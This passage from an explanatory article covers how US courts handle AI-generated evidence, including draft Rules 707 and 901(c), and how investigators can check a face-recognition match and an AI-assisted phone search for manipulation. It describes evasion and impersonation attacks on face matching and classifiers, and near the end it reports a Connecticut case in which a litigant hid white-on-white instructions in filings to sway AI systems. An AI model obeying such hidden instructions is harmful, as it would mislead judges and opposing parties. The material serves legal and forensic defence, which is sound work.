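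### Expert evidence and the stalled Rule 707

If prosecutors do present a match through an expert, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires them to show it is more likely than not that the expert's evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

The rule doesn't clearly apply when there is no expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

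To close this gap, Furman's committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the four tests to machine output that a party offers without an expert. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics said that "machine-generated" could cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only well-funded parties could afford the necessary experts.

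In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires the party offering the output to give notice. It also ordinarily requires an expert, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 looks unlikely to be adopted. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Invited experts at an October meeting struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

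The draft would help courts deal with suspected attacks that use manipulated inputs. In its explanatory note, the committee tells courts to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether the other side can test it. But the committee also suggests that validation studies showing a low error rate might replace an expert. If those studies used only unmanipulated pictures, they would provide almost no evidence of how the system handles manipulated ones.

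The rule also wouldn't apply to most of the matches that worry defence lawyers. It covers evidence that a party presents at trial, so it wouldn't cover a face search that only supplied the suspect for a line-up.

### Claims that a recording is fake

American courts normally admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a stricter rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but is holding it back because few courts have faced the problem. In one survey, 15 of 931 judges reported a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts.

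Under the draft, a party who calls a recording fake must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that someone fabricated it, at least partly, with generative AI. The party relying on the recording must then show it is more likely than not authentic. The first step would make it harder for a suspect to discredit a genuine recording just by saying anyone can make a deepfake. Even if he had stored doctored copies on his phone, he would still need evidence about the prosecution's recording.

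The draft rule might miss the subtler attacks on police software. It defines generative AI as a system that creates synthetic content by imitating the data it receives. Someone could slightly alter the pixels of a genuine video to change a face match without using such a system. The committee is considering whether the rule should cover all AI.

### Checking one face match

Because the rules are incomplete, investigators have to preserve the evidence that would reveal an attack. Suppose a man emails police a clip from his doorbell camera, and a face search ranks one of his neighbours as the top candidate. The table lists what police should keep and check before they treat the neighbour as a suspect.

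| What to keep or check | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| The original file from the camera or its maker, as well as the emailed copy | Pixel changes that the sender made |
| Every frame police searched, with a record of any edits | A patch that works only at some angles, or a face that police altered |
| The software version, threshold, list length and date of the gallery | Evasion that a newer model might overcome |
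| Every candidate and score, including people the reviewer rejected | Evasion that removed the burglar, or an impersonation that left him lower on the list |
| Where the matching gallery photograph came from, and a second photograph of the same person | A morph or a false photograph in the gallery |
| Evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone looks like | Impersonation, a natural lookalike or a copied photograph |

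Police should obtain the original file first because the camera's maker may delete it. They should then search with both the original and the emailed copy. Ordinary recompression can change the scores slightly, so a small difference proves little. If someone else ranks first in the search with the original, police should find out who handled the emailed copy.

The full list is useful because police can use the pattern of scores to decide what to investigate next. Suppose the neighbour scores 0.82 and the next three people score about 0.60. Police would expect that gap from either a true match or a successful impersonation, so they should concentrate on where the video came from. If all four score about 0.60, the burglar may be missing from the gallery or may have evaded the search, so police should try other frames and leave the four people alone unless something else points to them.

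A search can also miss the right person because of an ordinary indexing error. Perritt explains that large searches use an index to avoid comparing every record in full, so a wrongly indexed photograph may never come up. The record of settings should therefore show whether the software compared the probe with the whole gallery.

A second algorithm or a human reviewer may catch some attacks, but phone location, payment records and footage from other cameras are better checks. Police should look at these before showing a witness a line-up. If they then hold a line-up, they should tell the judge in the warrant application that they found the suspect through a face search.

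### Checking one device search

Suppose police seize a phone from a suspected drug dealer. It holds 100,000 pictures and several thousand documents. A classifier selects 2,000 pictures for review, and a language model summarises the documents.

The examiner should first preserve the complete copy of the phone, with a cryptographic hash to show that nobody has changed it since. If the case depends on a few messages, extracting them again with another company's software could expose an attack like the one Signal described against Cellebrite's software. If the two extractions agree, the first program probably read the messages correctly, though what the messages say could still be false.

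The examiner should save the classifier's version, its settings and the score of every file. Evasion would hide evidence among the 98,000 pictures that were not selected, but many examiners might keep only the 2,000 that were. The scores also let someone run a later version and look for pictures whose ranking has changed sharply. Vendors retrain their models, so the version that produced the original ranking may soon be unavailable.

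The most direct check for evasion is to look through a sample of the rejected pictures by hand, and this works much better when other evidence guides the search. If the dealer altered 50 pictures of drugs so that the classifier rejected them all, an examiner who opens 300 of the 98,000 rejected pictures at random has about a 14% chance of finding at least one. But if a witness gives the dates of three deals, the examiner can sample only the rejected pictures from those days. If there are 600 of these and 20 show drugs, a random 300 would almost certainly include at least one of the 20.

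The dealer could also have changed the dates on his pictures. Police could then look for copies he sent to other people before altering his own, or for backups held by an online service. An unaltered copy might score highly on the same classifier, and comparing it with the copy on the phone would reveal the change.

False accusations need different checks. Opening a picture that the software has matched to known illegal material would expose most forced hash matches, in which someone has altered a harmless picture to trigger a match. If the picture is illegal, police still need to know how it got onto the phone. Account records and message history could show that somebody else sent it and that the phone's owner never opened it.

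For the summary, the examiner should save the questions, the vendor's built-in instructions if available, the exact text the model received and a log of everything it did. Civil courts are starting to deal with requests for such records. In a case against Shell Oil, a federal magistrate judge ordered an expert to hand over her AI prompts because they were part of her method, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The order is on hold while another judge reviews it, and criminal cases have different disclosure rules.

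The same article shows why the wording of questions matters. An expert witness for the manufacturer 3M had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". A detective who asks a model to find proof that a suspect sold drugs may also get a one-sided answer, even if nobody has planted anything on the phone.

An examiner may be able to find a planted instruction by comparing the text the model received with the documents as they appear on screen and looking for words a person wouldn't see. In *AI in Litigation*, Medeiros and Ross describe a Connecticut civil case from August 2026 in which a man representing himself hid instructions in his filings, in white text on a white background, to make AI systems respond in his favour. The judge took away his right to file electronically and made him deliver future documents in person, on paper.

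Medeiros and Ross advise organisations to scan documents for suspicious instructions and remove hidden content. An examiner should remove it only from the working copy that the model reads, because hidden instructions in the original may be evidence that the suspect tried to mislead the investigation.
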